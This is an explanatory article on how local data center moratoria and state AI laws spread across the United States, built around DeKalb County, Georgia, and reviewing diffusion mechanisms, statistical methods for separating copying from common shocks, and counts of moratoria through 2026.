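# How Local and State Restrictions on Data Centers and AI Use Spread, and How They Shape National Regulation

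## What is policy diffusion, and which AI rules are spreading?

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's adoption of a policy changes the probability that another government adopts it. In the United States, the idea is relevant to two sets of rules related to artificial intelligence (AI). Towns and counties have been pausing or banning data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. State legislatures have been passing laws about how people and companies may use AI and what developers of AI models must do.

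On July 8, 2025, commissioners in DeKalb County, on the east side of Atlanta, Georgia, voted 4–3 to stop accepting data center applications for 100 days, a temporary halt known as a moratorium. Nearby Douglas County had adopted a 90-day moratorium in March, and Coweta County a 180-day one in May (WSB-TV, 2025). *DeKalb County Joins Neighbors With Temporary Data Center Ban*, a real-estate news article from Bisnow, describes the vote as the latest in a series of local pauses.

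If DeKalb's board would have voted for a pause even if its neighbors had done nothing, diffusion played no part, however close together the votes were. Nobody can observe how the board would have voted in that case, with the same zoning code, residents and developers. The narrow margin makes influence easier to imagine, since one commissioner who needed the reassurance of the votes in Douglas and Coweta would have been enough to decide the outcome.

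### Four mechanisms and the traces they leave

*The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes American states as learning from, copying and competing with one another, and as responding to federal "sticks and carrots". Diffusion scholars call these mechanisms learning, emulation, competition and coercion. Each would leave different evidence in DeKalb's records.

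Learning means adopting, adapting or rejecting a policy because of evidence about how it worked elsewhere. Signs of it would include a staff memo on what Douglas County achieved during its 90 days, or a clause that DeKalb's planners changed after a call to Coweta. There was little to learn from by July 8, because Coweta's pause was about two months old and Coweta did not adopt its permanent ordinance until December. DeKalb's November staff report on its proposed permanent rules credits Georgia Power, the Atlanta Regional Commission, data center developers and the public with key information, but no other county (DeKalb County, 2025). The Commission, a planning body for the metropolitan area, could still have passed lessons along. *Georgia's Data Center Boom* (Shockey, 2025), a slide deck by Commission planner Donald Shockey, mentions a 2025 event in Northern Virginia with sessions on data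 center policy, so anything DeKalb learned through the Commission may have come from Virginia rather than from a nearby county.

Signs of learning are clearer elsewhere in Georgia. Coweta County's spokesperson told GPB (2025), the state's public broadcaster, that the county had paused partly to "study how other counties are managing the issue". *Notes from Chris M* (2026), an advice sheet archived by the river-protection group WWALS, directs local employees drafting an ordinance to Douglas County's head of planning. Both cases concern what to write once a pause is in place, so they are better evidence about the permanent rules than about the decision to pause.

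Emulation, which some studies call imitation, means copying a government because of who it is, or because the policy has become normal, without regard to results. Evidence of it would be officials giving the number of other adopters as a reason. Griffin, a city south of Atlanta, did this in January 2026 in a resolution, quoted by WSB-TV (2026), which states that "many Georgia cities and counties have imposed moratoriums". The city's staff also planned to review how other places had handled the matter, so emulation and learning can occur in the same case. DeKalb's papers contain no similar statement. The draft text for the December extension, DeKalb County's *A Resolution Declaring a Moratorium on the Acceptance of Applications* (2025), cites local power, local water and residents' welfare, and does not mention any other county.

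Competition means adopting or avoiding a policy because another government's choice moves investment, costs or people across the border. A DeKalb commissioner might have voted for a moratorium because developers shut out of Douglas would now come to DeKalb, or against it because a pause would send tax revenue to the neighbors. WSB Radio's *DeKalb County Commission approves a 100-day moratorium on data center applications* says that several commissioners reported growing interest from developers, but it does not connect that interest with the earlier pauses. Commissioner Ted Terry, who argued for the moratorium, assured colleagues that it would not kill any project. The second kind of reasoning is explicit in Bartow County, northwest of Atlanta. Its administrator, Peter Olsen, told GPB "we'll take them" when speaking of places that oppose data centers, and he expects $36 million in tax revenue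 from the centers.

Coercion is pressure from another government, usually a higher one, through law, money or threats. A state order to pause, or a grant that depended on pausing, would be evidence of it. In June 2025, shortly before DeKalb acted, a Georgia state agency halted the regional reviews that large data center projects normally go through. But The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that the halt did not affect city and county zoning, and Shockey notes that the findings of such reviews are only advisory. Commissioners may have taken the state's move as a sign that the issue was serious, but it did not oblige them to do anything, so coercion is the easiest of the four to rule out here.

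### Why similar laws are weak evidence

Either diffusion or a common shock can produce a run of similar votes in one region. A common shock is an outside event that makes many governments act alike although none influences another. The Atlanta area had such a shock in its data center boom. Bisnow reported that the area's data center space had tripled in 2024 to 1 gigawatt, with more than 2 gigawatts under construction. In DeKalb County, a campus was proposed on about 95 acres in Ellenwood. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a national survey of data center moratoriums, ties the county's worries about diesel exhaust, water, noise and electricity rates to that proposal. The county also had no zoning rules for data centers.

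A common shock can make independent decisions look connected. In an invented example, a building boom has a 50 percent chance of reaching a metropolitan area. Each county has a 50 percent chance of adopting a pause in a boom year and a 5 percent chance in a quiet year, and no county influences another. If all we know is that one county has paused, the chance that its neighbor has too is about 46 percent. If the first county has not paused, the chance is about 21 percent. One county's vote therefore helps predict its neighbor's without affecting it. Researchers have statistical methods for separating influence from a common shock, but using them requires data on each county's exposure to the boom as well as the dates of the votes. The dates also need checking, since sources can disagree. The inventory *Georgia Moratoria* (2026) puts DeKalb's vote on June 25, 2025, but counting back 100 days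 from the expiry date of October 16 gives July 8, so the press reports are probably right.

Shared wording is sometimes stronger evidence that one government copied another, but it can also come from a common legal form or a template. When Troup County paused data centers in September 2025, its board listed six kinds of approval for which it would stop accepting applications, from special land use permits to certificates of occupancy. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Troup County's 90-day pause on data centers* (2025) gives the list, and the same six items appear in the same order in DeKalb's December text. However, DeKalb's lawyers also reuse their own language. That autumn they drafted DeKalb County's other *Resolution Declaring a Moratorium on the Acceptance of Applications* (2025), which concerns shops that sell sexual devices, with nearly the same recitals and the same 100-day period. A common legal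 form could therefore explain part of the match with Troup. WWALS's *High Technology Data Center Facilities* (2026) is a template ordinance with a blank for the name of any Georgia city or county. Two counties that used it would have matching laws even if neither knew of the other's, although WWALS would have influenced both.

Moratoria in places with no planned data center are more telling. *Georgia Moratoria* reports that Thomas County adopted a 12-month moratorium in January 2026, when nobody had plans for a data center there, and that Decatur County adopted an indefinite one in April under similar conditions. A local proposal cannot explain those votes. News from other counties might, but this would be policy diffusion only if the two counties were responding to other counties' moratoria rather than to their data centers.

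The evidence leans toward local causes for DeKalb's first vote. In WABE's *DeKalb extends data center moratorium to 2027 amid regulatory debate*, Terry later recalled that he knew very little about data centers, began hearing about the controversies around them, and then realized that the county had no process for approving one. Some of those controversies may well have been nearby, so other counties could have helped draw his attention to the issue. But there is no sign that any commissioner voted as they did because of the votes in Douglas or Coweta.

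### Limits on buildings and limits on AI

The rules now spreading fall into two families, and they behave differently enough that evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

Limits on infrastructure apply to data centers as buildings. The mildest common form is a zoning limit. DeKalb's planners proposed to keep data centers in industrial areas 500 feet from residential lots and half a mile from major transit stops, and to require a special permit for the largest. *Freeze Study Regulate Repeat* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Thompson Hine, reports that 34 Georgia counties and 23 cities had drafted data center language for their development codes by June 2026. A moratorium stops applications for a set time, normally while officials write such rules, whereas a ban has no end date. States can also withdraw tax breaks. Georgia has exempted data center equipment from sales tax since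 2018, and the legislature voted to end the exemption, but the governor vetoed the bill.

Pauses and bans are less distinct than their definitions suggest, because a pause can be extended or replaced by a ban. Terry told a town hall in December 2025 that the county could not legally make its moratorium permanent, citing "constitutional issues", as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported. In June 2026 commissioners rejected the permanent rules that the moratorium was meant to allow time for, according to DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* page. In July they voted 6–1 to continue the moratorium through March 2027, by which time a pause first set at 100 days will have lasted about 20 months. The city of Fayetteville, Georgia, adopted a 90-day moratorium in January 2026 and by early March had amended its zoning code to prohibit new data centers in every district. AI Now Institute's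 *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*, a guide for campaigners, gives the example of Groton, Connecticut, which moved from a one-year pause to a ban on data centers above 12,500 square feet.

Most limits on AI itself come from states. Some apply to the people and firms that use AI. Utah's law of March 2024, which *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) describes as among the first of its kind, requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks, and requires licensed professionals to disclose their use of AI at the start of a conversation. Other limits apply to developers. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most capable models to write safety protocols and build in a way to shut a model down. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Colorado's law of May 2024, as enacted, imposed a duty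 of care on both developers and deployers of systems that affect decisions such as hiring or lending.

A county can block a data center within its borders by refusing a permit. The noise and property tax revenue are local, while the people who use the computing may live anywhere. A developer refused in one county can also build in another, so a pause in one county can change how many proposals the next receives. Competition for or against these projects can then influence county policy. Officials can also inspect existing data centers, for example by driving to Douglas County to listen to the cooling fans.

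Software isn't tied to a site in this way. A company that offers a chatbot in Utah has to follow Utah's disclosure rule even if it moves its offices and servers to Nevada. States therefore have less reason to fear that rules on AI use will drive away investment, though a state that is home to many AI developers may still worry about them leaving. Unlike a rule on buildings, a state's rule on software can also affect how companies treat customers elsewhere. If separate versions for separate states cost too much, a company may apply the strictest state's rule to all its customers. Kohler links this to the "California Effect" and the "Brussels Effect", names for the power of a large market to set standards beyond its borders. Under the definition used here, a company's voluntary compliance in Ohio is not diffusion, because Ohio has adopted nothing. But it can make Ohio more likely to adopt a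 law, by making the law cheaper for firms to accept, or less likely, by making the law seem unnecessary.

Learning from other states is probably harder for this family of rules too, because discrimination by a hiring algorithm is hard to observe and a legislature may copy another state's law before it takes effect.

### Who has the power to make these rules

A government can copy another government's rule only if it has the authority to enact it. In the United States, that authority begins with the police power, the inherent power of states to pass laws for public health, safety, morals and general welfare. The federal government has no general police power and can act only under the specific powers the Constitution grants it. States use the police power directly when they regulate AI. For land, they delegate much of it to local governments, mainly through zoning, which divides territory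 into districts and sets the uses allowed in each. The version of the proposed ordinance that DeKalb County (2026) put before its board in January opens by citing both the county's duty to protect health, safety and welfare and the board's zoning powers.

Courts give local governments wide latitude in zoning. Since the Supreme Court's 1926 ruling in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty*, a zoning decision stands if its validity is "fairly debatable", and Bommarito argues that a moratorium with a legitimate planning purpose meets this test almost by definition. This makes a moratorium easy for other governments to copy. Local restrictions are more likely to fail on procedure. Jones County, Georgia, had to rescind its 2025 data center rules because officials had not given proper public notice.

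A local government's power depends on its state. Under Dillon's Rule, it has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that the grants necessarily imply, and those essential to its purposes. Courts resolve doubts against the locality. Under home rule, a local government may act unless the state has forbidden it. Bommarito counts about 31 states that apply some form of Dillon's Rule, and many mix it with home rule. Michigan's cities have home rule, while its townships do not.

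State law can limit which restrictions spread, as it does in Virginia. The state's supreme court held in 1975 that Fairfax County could not freeze development applications because state zoning statutes gave it no such power. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not impose a moratorium either. Instead, it ended automatic approval for data centers and now requires each one to seek special permission. An analyst who counted only moratoria would miss this change and might conclude that Loudoun's officials were indifferent to what other counties were doing, when they had a motive to impose a moratorium but lacked the legal power.

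A higher government can also take authority away through preemption, in which its law displaces a lower government's law. States can preempt localities because local power comes from the state, and Congress can preempt states when it legislates within its own powers. The most important distinction is whether the higher law sets a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Georgia set the required distance between a data center and the nearest home at 500 feet. DeKalb County could require 750 feet but not 300 if that were a floor, and no more than 500 if it were a ceiling. Stricter rules can therefore keep spreading from county to county under a floor but not under a ceiling. A preemptive law may also set no standard of its own, as would happen if Congress forbade states to regulate some aspect of AI without replacing their rules.

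### Sideways, downward and upward

Most of the spread in the DeKalb case is horizontal, meaning between governments of equal rank. The obvious route is between neighbors, and Mallinson and colleagues note that state legislators like to cite bordering states when they push a bill. Distance matters less when outside groups share examples. The AI Now Institute guide, for instance, presents Coweta's 180-day pause as a model for local governments anywhere in the country.

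Downward pressure comes from a higher government and need not involve force. Zoning spread this way after an advisory committee under Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover drafted a standard act in the 1920s that states could use to authorize local zoning. Adoption was voluntary, and within a decade a majority of states had adopted some version. Financial incentives exert stronger pressure, and preemption is stronger still. As an example of such incentives, Mallinson and colleagues cite Race to the Top, a federal program that made states compete for education grants.

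Upward spread occurs when local action raises the odds of a state law, or state action the odds of a federal one. By early 2026, WSB-TV was reporting on a lawmaker's bill to halt new data centers for a year, while Georgia cities and counties were adopting their own pauses. As with DeKalb, the question is whether the local votes prompted the bill. Success in the states does not guarantee a national law, and Mallinson and colleagues cite polarization and gridlock in Washington as reasons to doubt that one will follow. They also note that firms facing different rules in every state must learn each set and pay to comply with it, which gives them reason to lobby for federal preemption of state laws. State laws can therefore make a federal law more likely, but also make it less likely to resemble them.

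## How can researchers tell copying from a shared reaction?

Political scientists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly by studying state laws. The methods now available for studying data center moratoria are the ones they developed for lotteries and smoking bans. Most of these methods compare governments that had something to copy with governments that did not, which is difficult because the two groups usually differ in other ways too.

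### From rankings of states to event histories

Jack Walker (1969) ranked states by how early they tended to adopt 88 state programs, with New York, California and New Jersey near the top. He also grouped states that adopted many policies in a similar order and checked whether the groups matched regions. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, point out that this test can miss regional spread. If each policy starts in a different state and then spreads to neighbors, the order of adoption will vary from policy to policy, and the groups may not look regional.

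Virginia Gray's 1973 study of civil rights, welfare and education laws tracked the number of adopters over time. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) describes the usual pattern as an S-shaped curve, in which a few states adopt slowly, many follow quickly, and the spread tapers off as the total approaches 50. Gray explained the shape by contact between officials. If officials from every state mix freely, the number of new adopters each year is proportional to the number of states with the law times the number without it. That product is 225 with 5 adopters (5 × 45), 625 with 25, and 225 again with 45, so the curve is steepest in the middle.

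An S-curve is poor evidence of copying, though. Suppose each county will tolerate some amount of data center construction before it passes a moratorium, most counties' limits fall near the middle of the range, and construction rises steadily everywhere. The total number of moratoria would still follow an S-curve even if no county had heard of another's vote.

Berry and Berry instead asked what determines the probability that a given state adopts a policy in a given year. Earlier scholars had mostly studied either a state's own characteristics or its neighbors' adoptions, and Berry and Berry put both into one equation. They studied the state lottery, which New Hampshire introduced in 1964 and 27 states had by 1986. Their data have one row per year for each of the 48 contiguous states until it adopts a lottery and leaves the "risk set", the group of states that could still adopt one. Only 3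 percent of the about 900 rows record an adoption. Other social scientists and biologists were already using this method, called event history analysis, to study events such as job changes and deaths.

States were more likely to adopt lotteries in election years and if they were richer, and less likely if they had many religious fundamentalists. They were also more likely to adopt if their neighbors had lotteries. For a state in poor fiscal health in an election year, the predicted chance of adopting rose from 2.1 percent with no lottery next door to 30 percent with six. For a state in moderate fiscal health in the year after an election, it rose from 0.1 percent to only 6.5 percent. Berry and Berry take this difference as a sign that neighbors matter most where politicians already have a motive to act. That may well be true, but their equation has no separate term for it. The difference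 comes from the curved function that turns the model's scores into probabilities, so the lottery data do not really test the idea.

Counting the neighboring states that have adopted a policy also can't show why those neighbors matter. A lottery next door both gives officials information about how lotteries work and draws their residents across the border to buy tickets, so a state that then adopts its own could be learning from its neighbor, competing with it, or both.

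### The model and a worked example

A common modern form of the model, written here for counties and months, is:

$$\text{logit}(h_{it}) = a_t + b \cdot X_{it} + r \sum_j w_{ij}\, y_{j,t-1}$$

- $h_{it}$ is the hazard, the probability that county $i$ adopts a moratorium in month $t$ if it has not adopted one before. Its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln(h/(1-h))$. Researchers use it because it can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
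- $a_t$ is the baseline for month $t$, which all counties share. It rises when something makes every county likelier to act, such as a national news story.
- $X_{it}$ is the list of the county's own characteristics in that month, such as its income, its politics and any data center proposals before it. $b$ is the list of weights on those characteristics.
- $y_{j,t-1}$ is 1 if county $j$ had adopted by the end of the previous month and 0 if it had not. The lag is there because a cause has to come before its effect.
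- $w_{ij}$ is the weight of county $j$ among county $i$'s peers. The weights add up to 1, so the whole sum is the weighted share of peers that had adopted. With four equally weighted neighbors, one of which has a moratorium, the share is 0.25.
- $r$ measures influence. It is the amount by which the log odds rise when the share of adopting peers goes from 0 to 1. If $r$ is 0, what peers do makes no difference.

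The weights reflect an assumption about which counties influence which others. Weighting by shared borders makes sense if counties compete for the same developers, but membership in the same planning commission may better indicate which counties learn from each other. A researcher who picks the wrong peers can miss real influence.

In an invented example, a county's hazard is 2 percent a month when none of its neighbors has a moratorium, and the odds triple when all of them have one. In the model, this corresponds to $r = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. The odds rise from 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204, to 0.0612, which is a monthly probability of 0.0612/1.0612, or about 5.8 percent. Over a full year, the county's chance of adopting is $1 - 0.98^{12}$, or about 22 percent, if no neighbor adopts, and $1 - 0.942^{12}$, or about 51 percent, if all of them have adopted at the start. If half of them have adopted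 at the start, the odds are multiplied by the square root of 3, which gives a chance of 3.4 percent a month and 34 percent over the year.

The same $r$ raises the chance of adoption by much less in a county with little reason to act. If the starting hazard is 0.1 percent a month, tripling the odds raises the chance of adopting within a year from about 1.2 percent to 3.5 percent. A researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that such counties ignore their neighbors.

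### How a building boom can look like influence

A common shock, such as a wave of proposals in adjacent counties, can produce nearly the same numbers. A hypothetical example has many regions, each with a central county and six neighbors. In half the regions, developers file proposals in all seven counties at the start of the year, and in the other half they file none. A proposal triples a county's odds of adopting a moratorium in a given month, raising the probability from 2 percent to 5.8 percent. No county responds to what another does, so $r$ is 0.

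A year later, a researcher with no data on proposals looks at the central counties that have not yet adopted. If all six neighbors have adopted, there is a 99 percent probability that the region has proposals, and the central county has about a 5.7 percent chance of adopting in the next month. If no neighbor has adopted, there is a 96 percent probability that the region is quiet, and the central county's chance is about 2.1 percent. The researcher would conclude that adoption by neighbors nearly triples a county's chance of adopting.

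The monthly baseline $a_t$ only absorbs events that reach every county at once, so it does not fix this. A separate baseline for each region would do better, because it would compare counties that faced the same boom. The most direct remedy is to include the proposals in $X_{it}$, which should bring the estimate of $r$ in this example down to about zero. Berry and Berry use this reasoning to argue that a false neighbor effect would shrink once the model includes states' own characteristics. But this works only for characteristics the researcher has measured. If developers privately approach county officials months before filing, public filings will miss part of the shock.

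Controlling for proposals can also hide real influence. Suppose one county's pause sends a developer to a neighboring county, which then pauses in response to the developer's proposal. The first county influenced the second through competition, but a researcher who controls for proposals would attribute the second pause to the proposal. To classify the case correctly, the researcher would need to know whether the developer had planned to build in both counties from the start.

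A higher level of government can also cause the shared shock. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, describe how North Carolina passed a law that would block new local smoking rules but gave localities three months to adopt their own first. Localities passed 89 new regulations in that window, compared with 16 in all the years before. An obvious explanation is that they all had the same deadline, though on a chart the surge would look like very rapid copying.

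Even with good data on shocks, researchers must account for the fact that governments partly choose their peers. In a 2008 newsletter of the International Political Science Association's Committee on Concepts & Methods, Robert Franzese and Jude Hays list such selection alongside contagion and common exposure. If officials who already dislike data centers join the same advice network, their counties will tend to adopt restrictions together even if the advice changes no one's mind.

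### Pairs of governments

The model above shows whether adoption by peers matters, but not which peers matter or why. Researchers turned to dyadic models to answer those questions. In these models, each row of data pairs one government, as a possible copier, with another, as a possible source, in a single year. The outcome is 1 if the copier's policy moved toward the source's that year. The explanatory variables can describe the copier, the source, and the relation between them, such as whether the same party governs both.

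In *States as Policy Laboratories*, Volden (2006) used this design to study changes from 1998 to 2001 in the Children's Health Insurance Program, which the federal government and the states run jointly. States were more likely to move toward other states' successful policies than toward their failing ones. Success mattered especially when the change lowered the program's costs, or when a legislature made it rather than an administrative agency. This is better evidence of learning than a neighbor effect, because there is no obvious reason a recession or a rise in medical costs would push states toward the policies that happened to work elsewhere. Some states may still have reached the same good idea through their own analysis.

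Dyadic data can make an independent decision look like copying, a problem that *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (Boehmke 2009) examined with state policies on pain management. Suppose that 30 counties have moratoria and a 31st adopts one solely because of a local proposal. A dyadic dataset can record 30 movements toward another county's policy, even though none of those counties influenced the decision. Researchers can reduce the problem by excluding pairs in which neither government has the policy, because there is nothing to copy, and pairs in which both already have it, because they cannot move closer. The 30 records also come from a single decision, so a model that treats them as independent evidence will understate the uncertainty in its results. The method identifies convergence, and researchers need additional evidence to call it copying.

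### Networks inferred from the order of adoption

Both kinds of model require the researcher to specify in advance which relationships might matter. *Persistent Policy Pathways* (Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke, 2014; journal version 2015) instead inferred the relationships from the order in which states adopted 187 policies.

Their algorithm, NetInf, treats each policy as a cascade, which is a list of the states that adopted it and the dates when they did. It looks for a set of one-way ties between states that could explain many cascades at once. If Oregon adopts many different policies soon after California does, the algorithm is likely to include a tie from California to Oregon. A long gap between two adoptions is weaker evidence of a tie than a short one. The researchers inferred a new network for each year from 1960 to 2009, using only earlier adoptions so that no adoption could help to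 predict itself. The version that best predicted later adoptions had 300 of the 2,450 possible ties and used the previous 35 years of data.

Only 10 to 20 percent of the inferred ties ran between states that share a border. Bordering pairs make up about 9 percent of all possible pairs, so ties are somewhat more common between neighbors, but a study of bordering states alone would miss most of them. The ranking of leading states also differs from earlier work. Walker had ranked Florida 13th, while Desmarais and colleagues place it in the top five for nearly the whole period. Florida was often the first to adopt policies that New York and California never took up, so its adoptions help explain later ones that theirs cannot.

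As a check, Desmarais and colleagues searched newspapers for reports that a law was "modeled after" one in a named state. States with more outgoing ties had more such stories, with a correlation of 0.70, or about 0.50 on a logarithmic scale that reduces the influence of New York and California. This supports the general ranking of sources, but it is weaker support for any particular tie because the comparison uses each state's total and the press may notice California's example more readily than Florida's.

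Two states are unlikely to adopt dozens of policies in the same order by luck, but a lasting difference between them could still produce that pattern. If one state has a richer government and a longer legislative session, it may act first on every shared problem, and another may act two years later each time without considering what the first one did. The algorithm could then infer a tie that doesn't exist. Even when the tie is real, researchers can't tell from the order alone whether it reflects learning, emulation or competition, since each can make one state regularly act after another.

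A more basic obstacle is that data center moratoria are a single policy, and network methods need many. Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues have since assembled data on 728 state policies in *SPID*, which is ample for these methods, but a county that pauses data centers once contributes only one date. A researcher would have to infer the county network from other ordinances, perhaps on solar farms or short-term rentals, and assume that data center moratoria spread between the same counties. *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator* describes a method that estimates the network and the event history model together. This makes it easier to examine influence and local characteristics in the same analysis, but it cannot make up for missing data on where developers were looking for land.

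### Separating the mechanisms

Shipan and Volden's study of antismoking laws is probably the most relevant test for local governments. It covers the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000, and three kinds of restrictions: on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to tobacco. Each city appears once per year for each restriction it had not yet adopted, for a total of more than 32,000 observations. Because all four mechanisms can make a city respond to others, Shipan and Volden used a different measure for each. They first tested each mechanism without the other three, controlling for characteristics of the city and state.

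| Mechanism | Measure | Effect on a city's odds of adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living in places with the restriction | 49 percent higher for each additional 10 percentage points |
| Competition | Population of cities within about 10 miles that lack the restriction, relative to the city's own | 33 percent lower for a rise of one standard deviation |
| Emulation | Whether the nearest larger city in the state has the restriction | About three times as high if it does |
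| Coercion | A state law on the same subject; a state law that preempts local ones | 26 percent lower; 94 percent lower |

When all the measures were in one model, each still had an effect, but the nearest larger city's effect fell from about tripling the odds to multiplying them by about 1.6. Most of the apparent emulation of that city was also consistent with learning from cities across the state. The effects of state law hardly changed. A study with only one measure of influence can therefore attribute the effects of several mechanisms to one.

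Shipan and Volden also reasoned that emulation should fade quickly, since a city that just wants to resemble a leader has no reason to wait for results. When they replaced the measures with values from two years earlier, the emulation effect fell by nearly half, while the learning and competition effects each fell by less than a quarter. The effects also varied with city size. A larger neighbor's law raised the odds of adoption by 59 percent in a city of 50,000 and by 34 percent in one of 500,000. Competition stopped mattering at a population of about 147,000, while learning was stronger in bigger cities.

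The measure of learning is the weakest part of the design. It records an opportunity to learn, and Shipan and Volden justify it by arguing that antismoking laws were clear successes, with few repeals and many favorable health studies. A moratorium has no comparable record yet. The model's baseline also varies by year only for the country as a whole, so a health campaign that spread through one state's cities could raise both the share of people already covered by a law and the odds that each remaining city adopts one. The state-level controls, such as smoking rates and the ideology of the state government, might not account for such a campaign. A short local campaign could even produce the same short-lived effect that Shipan and Volden attribute to emulation.

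The problem would be worse with data centers, because the building boom is concentrated in particular states. Many of the places involved, such as Decatur County in Georgia, are also too small to have been in the antismoking sample. If the pattern by city size holds for smaller places, they should be less able to learn than the cities in the study, and more prone to emulation and to worries about competition.

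Experiments can rule out shared shocks as an explanation. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2017), by Daniel Butler, Craig Volden, Adam Dynes and Boris Shor, reports two experiments in national surveys of municipal officials. The officials read differing versions of short descriptions of other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures, and could choose to learn more. Officials ideologically predisposed against a policy were less willing to learn about it, but emphasizing that it had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere, could overcome this reluctance. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, a local boom cannot explain the difference. However, the experiments measured interest in another city's policy, and an official who asks for more information about a zoning rule may still vote against it.

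Officials can also want to learn about a policy's political effects. In *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, Gilardi (2010) used a dyadic design to study cuts to unemployment benefits in wealthy countries and found that right-wing governments tended to be more sensitive to information about the electoral consequences of such reforms. By analogy, a county commissioner might care more about whether the commissioners who voted for a neighboring county's moratorium kept their seats than about whether it produced a better zoning code.

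### Do the findings hold up?

Daniel Mallinson's 2021 reviews of the field cover a literature of hundreds of event history studies, most of them about a single policy. Single-policy studies are a weak basis for general claims, since a policy's attributes affect how it spreads, and a predictor that works for lotteries may fail for smoking bans. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, warn that results can change as more governments adopt a policy. An early study of medical marijuana laws found that they spread between ideologically similar states. When Mallinson and a co-author repeated the analysis with more years of data, they no longer found this pattern. The lottery study also covered only part of that policy's spread, as 44 states had adopted a lottery by 2013.

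Mallinson and Jansa attribute such changes to the stage a policy has reached. Early adopters tend to follow regional leaders, while later ones respond more to ideological peers and to a sense that the policy has become normal. Mallinson and Jansa have reviewed studies based on only 8 to 12 adoptions out of a possible 50, so a few more could greatly change the results. Journals also favor studies of policies that many states adopted, so too little is published about policies that failed to spread. The Health Care Compact, a conservative response to the Affordable Care Act, had reached only four states when researchers wrote about it.

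The claim that neighbors matter less than they used to can mean two things. Neighbors may lose influence as a given policy spreads, or geographic proximity may have become less important to the spread of state policies over the decades. Mallinson argues the second in *Who Are Your Neighbors?* (2021), adding that ideology remains important. Both could be true and a new policy might still show a strong neighbor effect. Neither claim necessarily holds for counties. A state legislator can read a distant state's bill as easily as a neighboring one's, but truck traffic, transmission lines and developers looking for land all cross county borders.

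A study of data center moratoria also has to decide which counties to count as potential adopters (the risk set). Standard event history models assume that every county in the data will eventually adopt. That is probably false for a remote county with no spare electricity and no interest from developers. Mallinson and Jansa point to "cure" models, a name borrowed from medicine, which also estimate the probability that a government will never adopt. A researcher who ignores that possibility could mistake a county that never had a data center project to pause for one that considered its neighbors' moratoria and decided against its own.

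## How did data center moratoria spread from county to county?

The first cluster of American moratoria on large computing sites responded to cryptocurrency mining, in which warehouses full of computers earn digital money by running calculations. Wenatchee, in central Washington, paused new mines in February 2018. East Wenatchee and Leavenworth followed in March, and Chelan and Douglas County in April. Bommarito's inventory of moratoria, which runs through April 2026, lists very few more until 2023, when another cluster formed around Asheville, North Carolina. Buncombe and Henderson counties paused mining that May, and Madison County followed in June.

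Before 2025, few places adopted moratoria specifically on data centers. Groton, Connecticut, adopted a one-year moratorium in June 2022 on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute guide. Bommarito lists only six moratoria from 2024, and five of them cover cryptocurrency mining. The sixth, in Peculiar, Missouri, was a 100-day pause on data centers alone, adopted in August 2024.

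### From Georgia to most states

Marshall County, Indiana, paused data centers for two years in February 2025, in a measure that also covered solar farms, battery storage and carbon capture. Douglas County, Georgia, adopted a 90-day pause a month later. Coweta County followed in May and DeKalb in July. In September, five more Georgia counties (Clayton, Jones, Lamar, Pike and Troup) and two cities (LaGrange and Social Circle) adopted moratoria. By Bommarito's dates, Georgia had 12 moratoria by the end of 2025 and added another 12 in the first four months of 2026. Some of the later ones were far from Atlanta, in Brooks, Thomas and Decatur counties on the Florida border. In May 2026, Camden County became the first community on the Georgia coast to adopt one, according to News From The States.

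Michigan's moratoria came later and spread faster. Pittsfield and Howell townships were first, in November 2025, and by April 2026 Bommarito had 34 entries for the state, from the Detroit suburbs to the Upper Peninsula. Developers were also moving quickly, with at least 16 potential sites in ten counties by December 2025. In Ohio, Jerome Township adopted a nine-month pause in September 2025, and six more governments followed in December. Twenty-seven of Ohio's 35 entries date from January to April 2026.

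In Maryland, Bommarito lists a 180-day pause in Prince George's County, outside Washington, D.C., in September 2025 and a 90-day pause in Baltimore County in February 2026. S&P Global reported that Montgomery County, which borders Prince George's, later paused projects that did not yet have building permits.

Large cities began to act in 2026, with Cincinnati in February, Tulsa in March, Oklahoma City in April and Denver in May, according to Kiowa County Press' *More cities are pressing pause on data centers as local backlash grows*. Tulsa let major projects already in the pipeline go ahead. In June, Charlotte's council voted unanimously for a 150-day pause, and Thomae (2026), in *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments*, described communities of all sizes across North Carolina blocking new data centers. Local action in California increased sharply over the summer. Bommarito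 had only four entries there in April, while Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans that local governments had passed or proposed between June and late October.

By August 5, most states had at least one city or county that had "moved to pause" construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). That may already have been true in April, when Bommarito's entries covered 30 states. But in five of those states (Alabama, Maine, Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin) every entry was still pending, so only about half of all states had an adopted moratorium.

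### What Bommarito's inventory counts

The inventory contains 222 ordinances, resolutions and similar official acts. About 207 cover data centers, and the rest concern cryptocurrency mining, battery storage, solar or wind power. About 40 of the 222 cover mining, often together with data centers. In the text, Bommarito counts 59 acts from 2025 (the chart has 60, which fits the total of 213 dated acts) and 130 from the first four months of 2026. The pace rose from about 5 a month in 2025 to more than 32 a month in early 2026.

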